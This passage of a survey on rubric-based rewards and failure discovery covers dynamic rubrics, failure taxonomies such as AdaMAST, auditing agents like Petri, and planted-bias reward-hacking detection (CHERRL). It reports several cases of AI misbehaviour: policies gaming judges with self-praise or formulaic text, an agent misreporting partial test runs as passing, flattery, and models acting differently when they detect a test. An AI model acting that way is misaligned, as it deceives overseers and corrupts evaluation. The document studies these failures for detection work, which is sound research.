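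The same formula discourages the writer from naming rare faults. With 16 answers, a criterion that separates eight from eight scores 0.25, while one that separates a single dangerous answer from the other 15 scores 0.06. Even so, a model trained with DynamicRubric now writes the AI answers in WeChat's search service, which handles tens of millions of requests a day.

### The odds of catching a rare fault

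A criterion writer can name only the faults in the answers it reads. Dynalize gives enough detail to estimate how often it would have the chance. Suppose a fault occurs in a share f of rollouts, independently of the prompt and of other rollouts. The chance that a group's two sampled rollouts include the fault is:

p = 1 − (1 − f)²

A penalty needs evidence from at least two of the 16 groups, so the chance that the fault qualifies in one round is:

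1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − 16p(1 − p)¹⁵

A run of 200 steps has 40 rounds.

| Share of rollouts with the fault | Qualifies in one round | Qualifies at least once in 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 4% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 2% |

A fault that occurs in one of every thousand rollouts would appear about 100 times in the run's 102,400 rollouts, but the proposer reads only 1,280 of those rollouts. If the finished model answered a million questions a day with the same fault rate, about 1,000 answers a day would contain the fault.

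Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that GLM 5.2 detects the fault whenever it can. Its instructions also allow only higher-scoring replies as evidence. If half the cases of a fault that occurs in 1% of rollouts are in such replies, the fault qualifies in about 35% of runs instead of 80%. Faults that cluster on certain prompts are also harder to catch. If one prompt in a hundred always produces the fault and the others never do, the fault still occurs in 1% of rollouts, but two affected prompts appear together in only about 36% of runs.

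If the proposer read all 512 rollouts in each round, a fault that appears in 0.1% of rollouts would qualify in about 98% of runs instead of 2%, although a model that reads 16 times as much text may notice less of it. Accepting evidence from a single group would raise the 2% to about 72% with no extra reading, but more of the penalties would then rest on a single odd reply.

A penalty for a rare fault may also be short-lived, because a penalty lapses when no sampled rollout triggers it. If a fault occurs once in a thousand rollouts, even a full batch of 512 will contain no instance of it 60% of the time. The entry could therefore drop off the list soon after it is added.

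Faults that raise the reward are much easier to catch, because training makes them more common. Replies beginning with "Okay" were so rare at first that a sample of 32 would probably have contained none. By the time they made up a tenth of all replies, almost any sample would have contained several. A growing list therefore works best for these faults. A dangerous instruction that never affects the score can remain at one answer in a thousand throughout training, so a developer would have to look for it in other ways, such as searching transcripts from the deployed model.

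### Faults that every answer shares

A fault can also stay off the list because every response shares it. DR Tulu's writer is told to leave out criteria that apply equally to all the responses, and the buffer deletes any that get through. If all eight limewater answers tell the reader to stopper the flask, a criterion against that advice applies equally to all of them, so the writer omits it or the buffer deletes it.

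OnlineRubrics can at least detect such a fault when it uses the initial model as its control, if the initial model's answers are free of the fault. The previous policy is a less useful control because it is only one step older and probably has the same fault. This is a reason to prefer the initial model, even though the two versions scored about the same on everyday prompts.

Naming the fault may still change nothing, because a penalty on every rollout in a group cancels out. The policy can learn from the penalty only if it sometimes gives an answer without the fault. When 60% of replies opened with "Okay", an average of six or seven in each group of 16 opened differently. Once nearly every story is about something galactic, few groups contain a story about anything else for training to reinforce.

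The best time to add a criterion is therefore while a fault is spreading. A developer who finds a shared fault late may have to return to an earlier checkpoint or train the policy on examples of better answers.

### What the criterion writer fails to notice

The list can get worse if the model that writes new criteria makes a mistake. If o3-mini counted the false claim about the limewater test as a strength, as Rezaei and colleagues did, it would add a criterion that rewards the claim. A false statement that had no effect on the score would then earn points, and training would make it more common.

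The prompt also influences which faults the proposer finds. GLM 5.2's prompt gives examples of typical exploits, including excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings. Most of the 20 counselling penalties are of these kinds, and stacked questions appear in all three counselling runs that Baldo and colleagues describe. The repetition may reflect what the reward models score highly, the examples in the prompt, or both. None of the 20 penalties concerns overlooking a patient's risk of suicide or giving unsafe advice, either because the policy had no such faults or because the proposer did not find them.

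Dynalize focuses on trade, in which a fault raises the score. Its instructions exclude flaws in lower-scoring replies and anything that higher- and lower-scoring replies have in common. These exclusions make sense for a method meant to stop reward hacking, but they leave out most cases of neglect. If the policy gradually stops warning readers about gas pressure because warnings don't raise the score, the warnings will be missing from higher- and lower-scoring replies alike.

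Every penalty must also be checkable from a single reply and the conversation before it. This excludes faults that exist only across many answers, such as telling the same story to everyone. Dynalize can act on them indirectly by penalising each instance of the repeated feature, but it then also penalises natural uses, such as an occasional "Okay".

### Cost and comparable scores

The methods differ greatly in how often they call the writer. The figures below are calculated from the published settings and count only the calls that propose criteria. For OnlineRubrics, they cover the run on everyday prompts.

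| | OnlineRubrics | DR Tulu | Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer reads | Eight pairs of answers per prompt | All eight reports per prompt | 32 rollouts every five steps |
| New criteria apply to | That prompt | That prompt | Every prompt |
| Calls in a full run | About 36,000 | About 128,000 | 40 |

Separate lists for each prompt can include details such as the right reaction conditions, but the writer has to find a general fault again on every prompt where it occurs. Dynalize has to find a fault only once, and it needs so few calls to the writer that the writer can be a large model. Its main extra computation is running the smaller judge on every rollout. RubricArmor needs several rounds of calls for each rubric, but a developer runs them only once, before training, and can reuse the repaired rubrics.

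Changing the list also changes what a score means. One new penalty lowered the score for the same stoppered-flask answer from 1.00 to 0.67. A developer watching the average reward during training could mistake a stricter list for a worse model, or miss a real improvement because the list grew stricter at the same time.

Scores for the same prompt can be compared within a training step, as they can under rubric dropout, but not between steps or runs. DynamicRubric's scores have no common scale because each set of answers gets its own rubric. Dynalize has an advantage here because a developer can plot the reward model's score separately from the penalties.

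To measure progress, developers therefore need a second measure that stays fixed. Rezaei and colleagues scored their policies on human-written rubrics without the added criteria, and Baldo and colleagues used outside benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found that the models with the highest training reward did not always do best on the benchmarks.

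## How are unnamed failures found in transcripts and deployed systems?

The criterion writers in the previous section read only training rollouts, and some of them look only for faults that raise the reward. Failure discovery is broader: a person or a model searches outputs for recurring faults without choosing the categories beforehand. The outputs can be test transcripts, robot logs or conversations with the public, so the search can find faults that training never made more common.

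### Reading transcripts by hand

The usual manual method, open coding, comes from the social sciences. A reader goes through the material and writes a short label, called a code, beside anything that seems wrong. The reader then groups related codes, defines a category for each group, and relabels all the material with these categories, since they did not exist when the reading began.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies this method to traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did. It recommends reading each trace from the user's request to the end and looking for the earliest error. If a plan sends all later work to the wrong part of a program, the planning error is the failure to record, and the defects that follow are symptoms. The reviewer then groups the notes into five to ten themes. Themes such as planning or tool use may emerge, but the reviewer should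 not start with them. One early list it describes left out the failures that dominated the project's traces, even though public lists had related categories.

Readers also need a rule for when to stop reading traces. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of hidden faults in agents' code repairs, stopped when two batches of 50 traces in a row produced no new category. This works well for common faults, but a fault that occurs in 1% of traces has a 37% chance of not appearing in a given set of 100.

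A second reader can check whether the categories mean the same thing to somebody else. The standard measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the study of code repairs, two people labeled 35 suspected faults as real, partly real or false alarms, and agreed on 28 (80%). Given how often each person used each label, chance would produce 45% agreement, so kappa is about 0.63.

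### Criteria that change during grading

Reading outputs also changes what people count as a fault. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build an evaluator with a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, collects the user's grades of good or bad on some outputs, and picks the automatic checks that best match those grades. The participants worked for up to 40 minutes, thinking aloud. Most graded a model's attempts to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets.

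Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more answers, they accepted those in which most entries were proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable if the tweet contained only "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

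People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. A rubric that somebody writes before reading any outputs will probably have gaps. One of the two participants who graded outputs first found rules that were missing from the prompt. A participant who started with the criteria said the tool should make everyone read at least 20 examples.

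Adding a criterion closes a gap, but reinterpreting an existing one can let through failures it used to catch. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may be a sensible correction, or it may mean that the reader has got used to a common fault. Drift also affects the grades. One participant twice marked an output bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because people adapt their criteria to whatever the model produces. Their study can't test this, since the sessions were short and nearly everyone worked on the same simple task.

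Later research supports the view that standards keep changing. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. They used only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, identified by network address, also became harsher over time.

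Voters' preferences between the two models were steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The data don't include the models' answers, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters noticed new kinds of fault or became stricter about old ones. Either way, a "bad" label from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, so a developer who compares failure rates across months should have people regrade some old outputs alongside the new ones. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) similarly uses a set of control ideas to correct for the change between two rounds of scientists' ratings of AI-generated research ideas.

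### AdaMAST

Language models can do much of the reading. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), five models coded the failures of agents that write research reports, and the researchers worked with the models to turn the results into a list. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, which automates the process further. AdaMAST grew out of MAST, a fixed list of 14 ways teams of AI agents fail, which members of the same group had derived from hundreds of annotated traces.

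Cemri and colleagues argue that no list written in advance can cover the roles and tasks of a system that nobody has built yet. AdaMAST therefore writes a new list for each system from its own traces. Only the three top-level headings, or axes, are fixed, and they depend on where a developer would make the repair:

- System-level failures call for a change to the software around the agents. An example is a run that ends before the task is finished.
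- Role-specific failures call for a change to one agent's job, such as a coordinator that combines conflicting answers.
- Domain-specific failures call for more knowledge of the subject, such as a physics solution that breaks a physical law.

The codes under these headings come from four phases:

1. **Analysis.** A model describes the subject, the agents' roles and common errors from a sample of traces. A simple program also searches for signs such as loops and tool errors.
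2. **Curation.** The model proposes codes for each axis, each with a name, a definition and a pattern of evidence.
3. **Consolidation.** It merges duplicates and rejects codes that the traces don't support.
4. **Agreement.** Four models independently look for failures in five new traces, then compare notes and assign codes. The list passes if their average kappa reaches 0.75 on the three axes and coverage reaches 0.70. Otherwise, the system merges codes that overlap, adds codes for failures that fit none, relabels codes whose meaning has shifted, and tries again, for up to five rounds.

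The same edits can update the list when the agent changes. In 203 recorded runs, the first three phases reduced the median list length from 24 codes to 20.

One failure list, for an agent that repairs software, includes a category for running only some of the tests and reporting that everything passed. A judge found this in 61 of 150 sessions. A user who read only the agent's final message could not detect it.

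To test whether experts would recognise such codes, Cemri and colleagues used TRAIL, a collection of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled with a handmade list of 20 categories. A panel of four models then labelled the same traces, once with the engineers' list and once with 29 codes from AdaMAST. The models' agreement with the engineers (kappa) was 0.516 with the engineers' list and 0.682 with the AdaMAST codes.

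The AdaMAST codes may be easier to apply because they are more specific. Where the engineers' list has "incorrect problem identification", AdaMAST has six codes, including one for mistaking one entity for another and one for working from the wrong point in time.

However, 0.682 measures agreement only on whether a failure concerns reasoning, planning or the system. On the 20 detailed categories, agreement was about 0.34, even after the models had discussed their answers. The 0.682 figure also counts failures that only one of the four models reported. When at least two had to report a failure, agreement with the AdaMAST list fell to 0.500. Cemri and colleagues do not give the matching figure for the engineers' list.

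The comparison also gives little evidence about new kinds of failure. AdaMAST found almost everything on the engineers' list without seeing their labels, and in finer detail, but it added hardly anything to it, since 28 of its 29 codes have a clear counterpart there.

The lists differ between subjects. Cemri and colleagues compared lists for six domains, such as competitive programming and university-level mathematics. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of shared codes by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.14, so two lists of 20 codes would share about five. When the researchers reduced the lists to general failures, such as loops and wrong formats, the overlap rose to 0.50. Some of the remaining difference may come from wording, since a model can name the same fault in two ways. Running AdaMAST several times on the same traces and comparing the lists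 would show how much.

### How much better than a fixed list?

Cemri and colleagues used the lists to guide a program that redesigns an agent, to remind an agent of likely mistakes while it works, and to pick the best of five finished attempts at a task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. In the column for neither list, redesign and SWE-agent used free-text feedback, Claude Code received no added feedback, and the last three rows used an existing selection method.

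| Use | Neither list | MAST | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign, olympiad problems | 87.9 | 89.5 | 91.9 |
| Reminders, Claude Code | 64.0 | 67.3 | 70.7 |
| Reminders, SWE-agent | 60 | 68 | 70 |
| Selection, terminus-2 | 71.2 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Selection, Claude Code | 61.2 | 69.0 | 72.4 |
| Selection, ForgeCode | 86.5 | 88.8 | 89.9 |

AdaMAST beat MAST every time, but by only one task out of 50 for SWE-agent and one out of 89 for ForgeCode. On the olympiad problems, the margin was 16 out of 655, from a single redesign run with each list. For SWE-agent, most of the gain over free-text feedback came from having any failure list at all.

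Other tests suggest that the exact categories often matter little. For selection, a list that AdaMAST had written for olympiad mathematics did at least as well as the matching list with all three agents. Selection relies largely on a learned selector and on simple signals, such as the number of error messages. The matching list did help more in redesign, where using it gave a score of 37.8% on a set of only 40 science questions, compared with 33.3% and 35.6% for lists from other subjects. On another small test, a prose summary of the same failures did at least as well as the codes.

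A list of process faults can also mislead a judge. When Cemri and colleagues had models check a run for every fault code on the list before predicting whether it had succeeded, the models' accuracy on mathematics fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. The models found real faults in runs that had still reached the right answer, and marked those runs as failures.

### Looking for gaps in an existing list

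AdaMAST writes a new list, but a developer can also ask a model to look for gaps in an existing one. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this while building a test for judges of long conversations. It started with failure types from earlier research and gave Gemini 3.1 Pro examples from two public sets of conversations. It told the model to label each conversation with the existing types, identify cases that didn't fit, and propose new or refined types for them, with explanations.

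Asking directly for failures that don't fit the list should help, because models given only a list often choose a wrong option from it. But the prompt also limited Gemini to proposing changes "supported by repeated evidence". This requirement can exclude a serious but rare fault, as can Dynalize's rule that a penalty needs evidence from two groups.

Tang and colleagues reviewed every proposal themselves. They merged or dropped overlapping types and excluded broad faults, such as factual error, because more specific types could cover them in a conversation. The final list has seven types, including forgetting an earlier instruction and answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. It has no category for failures that fit none of the seven.

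Those decisions suited a test that planted one clearly defined fault in a conversation and checked whether a judge could name it. They would suit a general evaluator less well. A false claim about limewater is a factual error even if the assistant never contradicts it, and none of the seven types clearly describes a wrong answer to a question that the source material does cover.

In the same test, weak judges that couldn't apply the list well labeled many contradictions, needless refusals and failures to ask for clarification as "evasion", which covers answers that avoid the user's real question. A developer who relied on such a judge to find gaps in the list would see a large evasion category and few failures that fit no category.

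### Robot and driving logs

Robots produce too many hours of video for people to review. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, start with recordings of failures, such as collisions or unsuccessful kitchen tasks. Their system keeps the frames around each failure that differ most from one another, and a model that can interpret images writes an explanation of the likely cause. A second model groups the explanations several times, using differently worded instructions, and combines the results into one list of categories. It then assigns each recording to a category or flags it as an outlier.

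Gupta and colleagues tested this on simulated kitchen robots whose failures experts had already sorted into eight types. They grouped the explanations several times and combined the results into one list, which covered all eight types according to a model that scored how well the categories matched. Individual runs covered 90% on average, so repeating the grouping helped. An older method based on word patterns grouped recordings by objects such as mugs, pots and sinks, regardless of what caused the failure.

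The explanations were less reliable than the list. They matched the experts' accounts in 76% of the simulated failures and 57% of those on a real robot. Gupta and colleagues warn that these models can give plausible but wrong explanations. If a model makes the same mistake about many recordings, they will form a coherent category with the wrong cause.

In simulated offices, the system found that a navigation robot ran into glass doors, blank walls and thin objects that stuck out. Researchers had already identified some of these by hand, but the system had no list of them. It discovers new causes of failures that somebody has already recorded. A collision is easy to record, but a chat log doesn't show the harm from advice to stopper a flask unless the user comes back to report an accident.

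### Auditing agents

An auditing agent creates situations that haven't yet come up in a system's logs. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025. A researcher describes a scenario or a suspicion in a short seed instruction, and the agent holds a conversation with the model under test, simulating both users and tools. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agent can change tactics partway through. A judge scores each transcript on dimensions such as honesty and refusal, and flags risky ones for people to read.

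The conversation is therefore open-ended, but it is scored only on a fixed set of dimensions. If the model under test tells a simulated student to stopper the flask during a conversation about deception, the agent has brought out a dangerous fault by accident. The transcript may still get good scores on every dimension, in which case nobody is likely to read it. People might find such faults by reading a random sample of transcripts with good scores.

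Petri's first published run used 111 seed instructions on 14 models and elicited behaviours including whistleblowing, in which a model reports apparent wrongdoing to others. The release announcement, *Petri*, argues that a team that can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Automation lets a team test many more, but each seed still starts from an idea of what to look for. The run also can't show how common a behaviour is in ordinary use, because researchers chose the scenarios.

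Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests more realistic, because a model that detects a test may behave differently. A test that the model detects can miss failures that appear only when the model takes the situation to be real, and a longer list of dimensions would not solve this problem.

### Production conversations

Real users bring up situations that no researcher would think to simulate. OpenAI searches past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. A reasoning model then checks whether ChatGPT did anything misaligned that might have caused the change, and the system groups the answers into common themes. The question to the model is open-ended and the themes come from the conversations, but the signal used to select those conversations is fixed.

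Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec. That makes them a good place to look, but most breaches may still be elsewhere. If 5% of conversations show a worsening mood, for example, they would make up only about a tenth of the conversations with breaches.

The search is also weakest at finding faults that please users. Many users liked the flattery of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, so their mood would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI says it uses mood only to find conversations worth examining and does not train its models to improve it, which at least avoids rewarding more flattery.

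OpenAI has also tested whether old public conversations can reveal the faults of new models. It cuts off conversations from WildChat, a public collection, partway through and has the new model write the next reply. OpenAI reports that this brought out "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 Thinking, which had learned to use web search as a calculator. A user who got the right sum would have no reason to complain, so a search based on users' mood would probably miss this fault. But OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, so the test shows that the method can reproduce a known fault, which is easier than recognising a new one.

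Limited use inside a company can reveal new failures before the public sees them. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who tried a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### How open is the search?

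A model can report a fault only if it recognises it as one. For system-level and domain-specific codes, AdaMAST's model first suggests likely failures from its general knowledge and then keeps those that the traces support, so that knowledge influences which failures it looks for. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), researchers labelled 705 user-reported problems with open models by hand, partly because new kinds of failure are often missing from a language model's training data. People also miss failures, as the false claim about limewater showed, but a chemist and a programmer will miss different ones.

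Two readers can draw up different lists from the same failures. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes between the errors people observe, the categories they put them in, and the underlying failure modes, which nobody can measure directly. The number of categories in a list depends partly on how finely its writer divided the errors. Gupta and colleagues accept that there is no single correct list of robot failures. A discovered list can therefore be useful without being the only reasonable one, but its length is poor evidence of how many kinds of failure exist.

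Discovery also favours frequent faults. About a fifth of AdaMAST's codes account for 60–80% of the failures it reports, and its redesign method passes on only the five to seven most frequent codes. But frequency is a poor guide to importance. In the software sessions, the agent misreported partial test runs much more often than it changed unrelated parts of the program. It failed to solve the task in 41% of the sessions with a misreported test run, not much above the overall failure rate of 34%, but it failed in 11 of the 12 sessions with unrelated changes. This makes Gupta and colleagues' outliers useful, because a person can read them one by one even when there are too few to form a group.

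Agreement between annotators doesn't solve these problems. Cemri and colleagues say that their agreement test shows only that models can apply a list consistently. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of model judges can agree while moving away from human judgement. If all four annotators think a stoppered flask is good laboratory practice, they will agree perfectly and miss the danger.

The agreement test can remove correct findings. At least two of AdaMAST's four annotators must report a failure for it to count. Suppose each has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle fault, independently of the others. There is then a 59% chance that at least one notices it, but only an 18% chance that two or more do. Merging codes can also raise agreement by hiding a useful distinction. Annotators might often confuse "omits eye protection" with "omits the vent". Merging the two into a code for incomplete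 safety advice would end the confusion, but the developer could no longer see how many answers omit the vent and would burst the flask.

A better test of a category is whether acting on it reduces failures. Gupta and colleagues used their categories to collect extra training data for the office robot, mostly near things like blank walls and thin objects. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when they collected the same amount of data evenly across the building. They did not test data collected around past collisions without using the categories, so we can't tell whether the categories mattered or only the locations.

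AdaMAST offers a similar check. Among the tasks that SWE-agent failed, a judge blamed stray or unwanted changes in the final patch 13 times when the agent worked without a list, and never when the agent's instructions included the AdaMAST list. But the judge blamed superficial testing 12 times without the list and 14 times with it, so naming that fault did not stop the agent from committing it.

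## How can one tell how much a list still misses?

Even after adding every failure found in the transcripts, a developer can't directly count the failures the list still misses. The developer can gather indirect evidence by comparing scores given with and without the list, hiding a known entry to see whether anything recovers it, planting faults to see whether the score drops, or tracking how often reviewers still find a new kind of failure.

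### Scores with and without the list

If a judge picks one answer when it has the list and the other when it doesn't, the list may be missing something. Mahmoud and colleagues found this reversal on most of their medical prompts. The test isn't conclusive either way, though. The judge may reverse because it marks down long answers when it has no list, and it may pick the same answer both times because it misses the same fault with and without the list.

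A reversal also doesn't name the missing item. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can, called completeness probing. A model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion on the rubric. A reviewer model, which sees only the task and the answer, lists what a good answer would still need, and another model call turns the relevant omissions into criteria. For example, this might reveal that a limewater rubric has no criterion for a warning about gas pressure. *Rubricon* also uses negative probing, which, much like *RubricArmor*, starts from deliberately bad answers.

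Of the automatic methods tested, Rubricon produced the rubrics that ranked frontier models' answers most like expert rubrics did, by a margin of 9%. A fault that the experts had also left out would not affect this figure. Rubricon also deletes a criterion if a weaker model's answers meet it more often than a stronger model's by over ten percentage points. Such a criterion is usually misguided, but if the stronger model recommends the stopper more often because its laboratory instructions are more detailed, this step would delete the criterion against the stopper.

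### Hiding a known entry

The LEG experiment withheld four harm topics from a classifier's training data, and the classifier still recognised three of them almost as well as before. A developer can test a discovery method similarly by deleting an entry such as "omits the vent" from the list and checking whether a fresh search of the transcripts finds it again. The result will probably be too optimistic, because somebody has already noticed any failure the developer can delete, and the training data of the model doing the search may include descriptions of it.

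Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, tested whether a rubric itself shows signs of a missing entry. They damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, one of which was to delete some of the criteria, and measured 17 properties of each rubric before and after. One property was the content validity ratio, an old measure from personnel testing:

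ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / (half the panel)

A language model played a panel of five experts. If four of them call a criterion essential, its ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5, or 0.6.

A simple classifier identified the type of damage correctly 75% of the time from the changes in the 17 properties. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the task and the rubric, scored 56.7% and recognised 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. However, the classifier compared each damaged rubric with the complete original, which no developer has. Deleting criteria left the content validity ratio roughly unchanged and showed up mainly as a shorter list. This is expected, since the panel votes only on criteria that are present. If all five experts call every item on a limewater rubric essential, the ratio is 1 whether or not the rubric mentions the flask.

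### What benchmarks count as a missing criterion

Several 2026 benchmarks hide a whole expert rubric and measure how much of it a model can reconstruct. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), experts used only the instructions to write rubrics for 1,147 pairs of answers. A criterion counts as missing if no item on the model's rubric matches it. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' criteria.

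In one instruction, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the answer to point this out and ask for the rate. The model-written one checks the arithmetic, so an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks. Such gaps have a large effect on verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash picked the better answer 58.0% of the time with its own rubrics and 85.3% with the human ones. Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

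Other definitions of a missed criterion give different counts for the same list. *RubricRAG* (2026) counts an expert criterion as missed if no generated criterion is similar enough to it, so the count depends on the similarity threshold. The audit in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) flags an item as partial if it tests one step of a longer procedure, then searches for the remaining steps. *RubricArmor* separates omitted criteria from those that are present but too vague to fail a wrong answer.

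A list can also miss a criterion that the model generated but a later step discarded. In *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol wrote criteria for legal and business reviews, such as checking a supplier before signing a contract. It searched the documents in several ways, for instance by contract clause and by company name, and produced 336 to 478 candidates per task. On four test tasks, the candidates covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria. An automatic ranking then chose the top 60, about as many as the experts had written, and these covered only 34.9%. The model therefore failed to generate 12% of the experts' criteria, and the ranking discarded another 53%.

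The ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others, which put unusual criteria at a disadvantage. New ways of searching the documents each added 6 to 10 percentage points of coverage, while generating more candidates in the old ways added at most 1.5. The same model judged whether two criteria matched, and nobody checked its matches by hand, so the exact percentages are provisional.

All these recovery rates are measured against the expert rubric as if it were complete. RubricBench told its annotators to write the essential conditions, usually four to six, rather than an exhaustive checklist. If the experts forgot to prohibit the stoppered flask and a model's rubric prohibited it, the benchmark would count that item as a hallucination.

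### Planting errors in answers

Planting errors in answers tests a list without needing a complete list to compare it with. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had another model insert one error into each of a set of medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, leaving the rest of each answer unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and false reassurance. The model inserted them without reference to the rubric. This matters because an error written to contradict a listed criterion tests only whether the judge applies that criterion.

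On three medical benchmarks, scores often stayed the same after an answer was altered to contain an error. In one case, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Rubrics did best when a criterion checked the fact that had been changed, and worse on additional errors that their writers had not anticipated. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80% of the reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. In the rest they did not, so some of the unchanged scores may have been reasonable.

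In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of correct and false answers from an existing dataset. They counted how often a detailed rubric scored the correct answer higher, with ties counting as half. On the hardest pairs, the result was 79%. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered it to 66% and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. Added criteria for known error types caught more of the planted errors but also flagged some of the original answers.

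Reviewers can use their detection rate on planted faults to estimate how many natural faults remain only if both kinds are equally easy to find. If they find 16 of 20 planted faults and 40 natural ones, this method estimates 50 natural faults in all. But planted faults come from somebody's list of known errors, so they are probably easier to find, and 50 is probably too low.

### Planting a bias in the judge

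In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit its evaluator, so it is hard to say whether a detector noticed in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the flaw is known. One judge scores each answer against its rubric, and a second judge checks for a single planted feature:

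training reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The researchers planted four biases: towards certain words, a warm tone with blessing phrases, self-praise, and a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medicine. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a bias raised it to 47.4.

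To date the onset, Wang and colleagues looked for the first step at which the average training reward exceeded the average rubric score by a set amount and the feature appeared in a set share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. They then gave several detectors the training logs, without the separate rubric scores or any hint about the bias.

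The researchers' own detector, RHDA, is an agent that compares early and late answers, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common it is, and narrows down when it began. The table compares the better version of RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simple monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 steps.

| Dataset and planted bias | Onset (range across thresholds) | RHDA | Claude Code with Opus | Simple monitor |
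|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words such as "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | no alert |
| HealthBench, "feel free" endings | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | no alert |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | no alert |

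RHDA's estimates fell inside the range or within six steps of it every time, and each run cost about five cents. The monitor judged each step separately, so it could easily miss a pattern that stands out only in a comparison of early and late answers.

The policy found a bias sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, and the policy began exploiting it more than 300 steps later than the planted words and tone. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover. The judge was just as flawed in those runs, so a training log with no sign of exploitation doesn't show that an evaluator has no gaps.

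CHERRL measures how well detectors find planted faults, and there are good reasons not to read its results as a detection rate for natural ones. The training reward and the rubric score differ only by the planted bonus. If the policy also learns to recommend stoppered flasks and the rubric has no item against it, the advice affects both scores equally and the gap between them stays the same. A detector that noticed the flasks would get no credit. Every planted feature also earns reward and is visible in the text, so CHERRL doesn't test for neglect, in which something useful slowly disappears.

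Wang and colleagues tested the detectors only on the six runs with exploitation, so the results don't show how often RHDA would raise a false alarm. A detector can also score well by giving the right date, even if its explanation is wrong. Another version of RHDA dated the HealthBench self-praise to step 459, one step from the reference, but labelled it a formatting template. A developer who wrote a criterion from that label would penalise the wrong behaviour.

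### Counting the categories seen once

The rate at which new categories appear gives an estimate that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of what to hide or plant. Ecologists have long used such rates to estimate how many species they have yet to see. The simplest method is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ categories seen exactly once / failures reviewed

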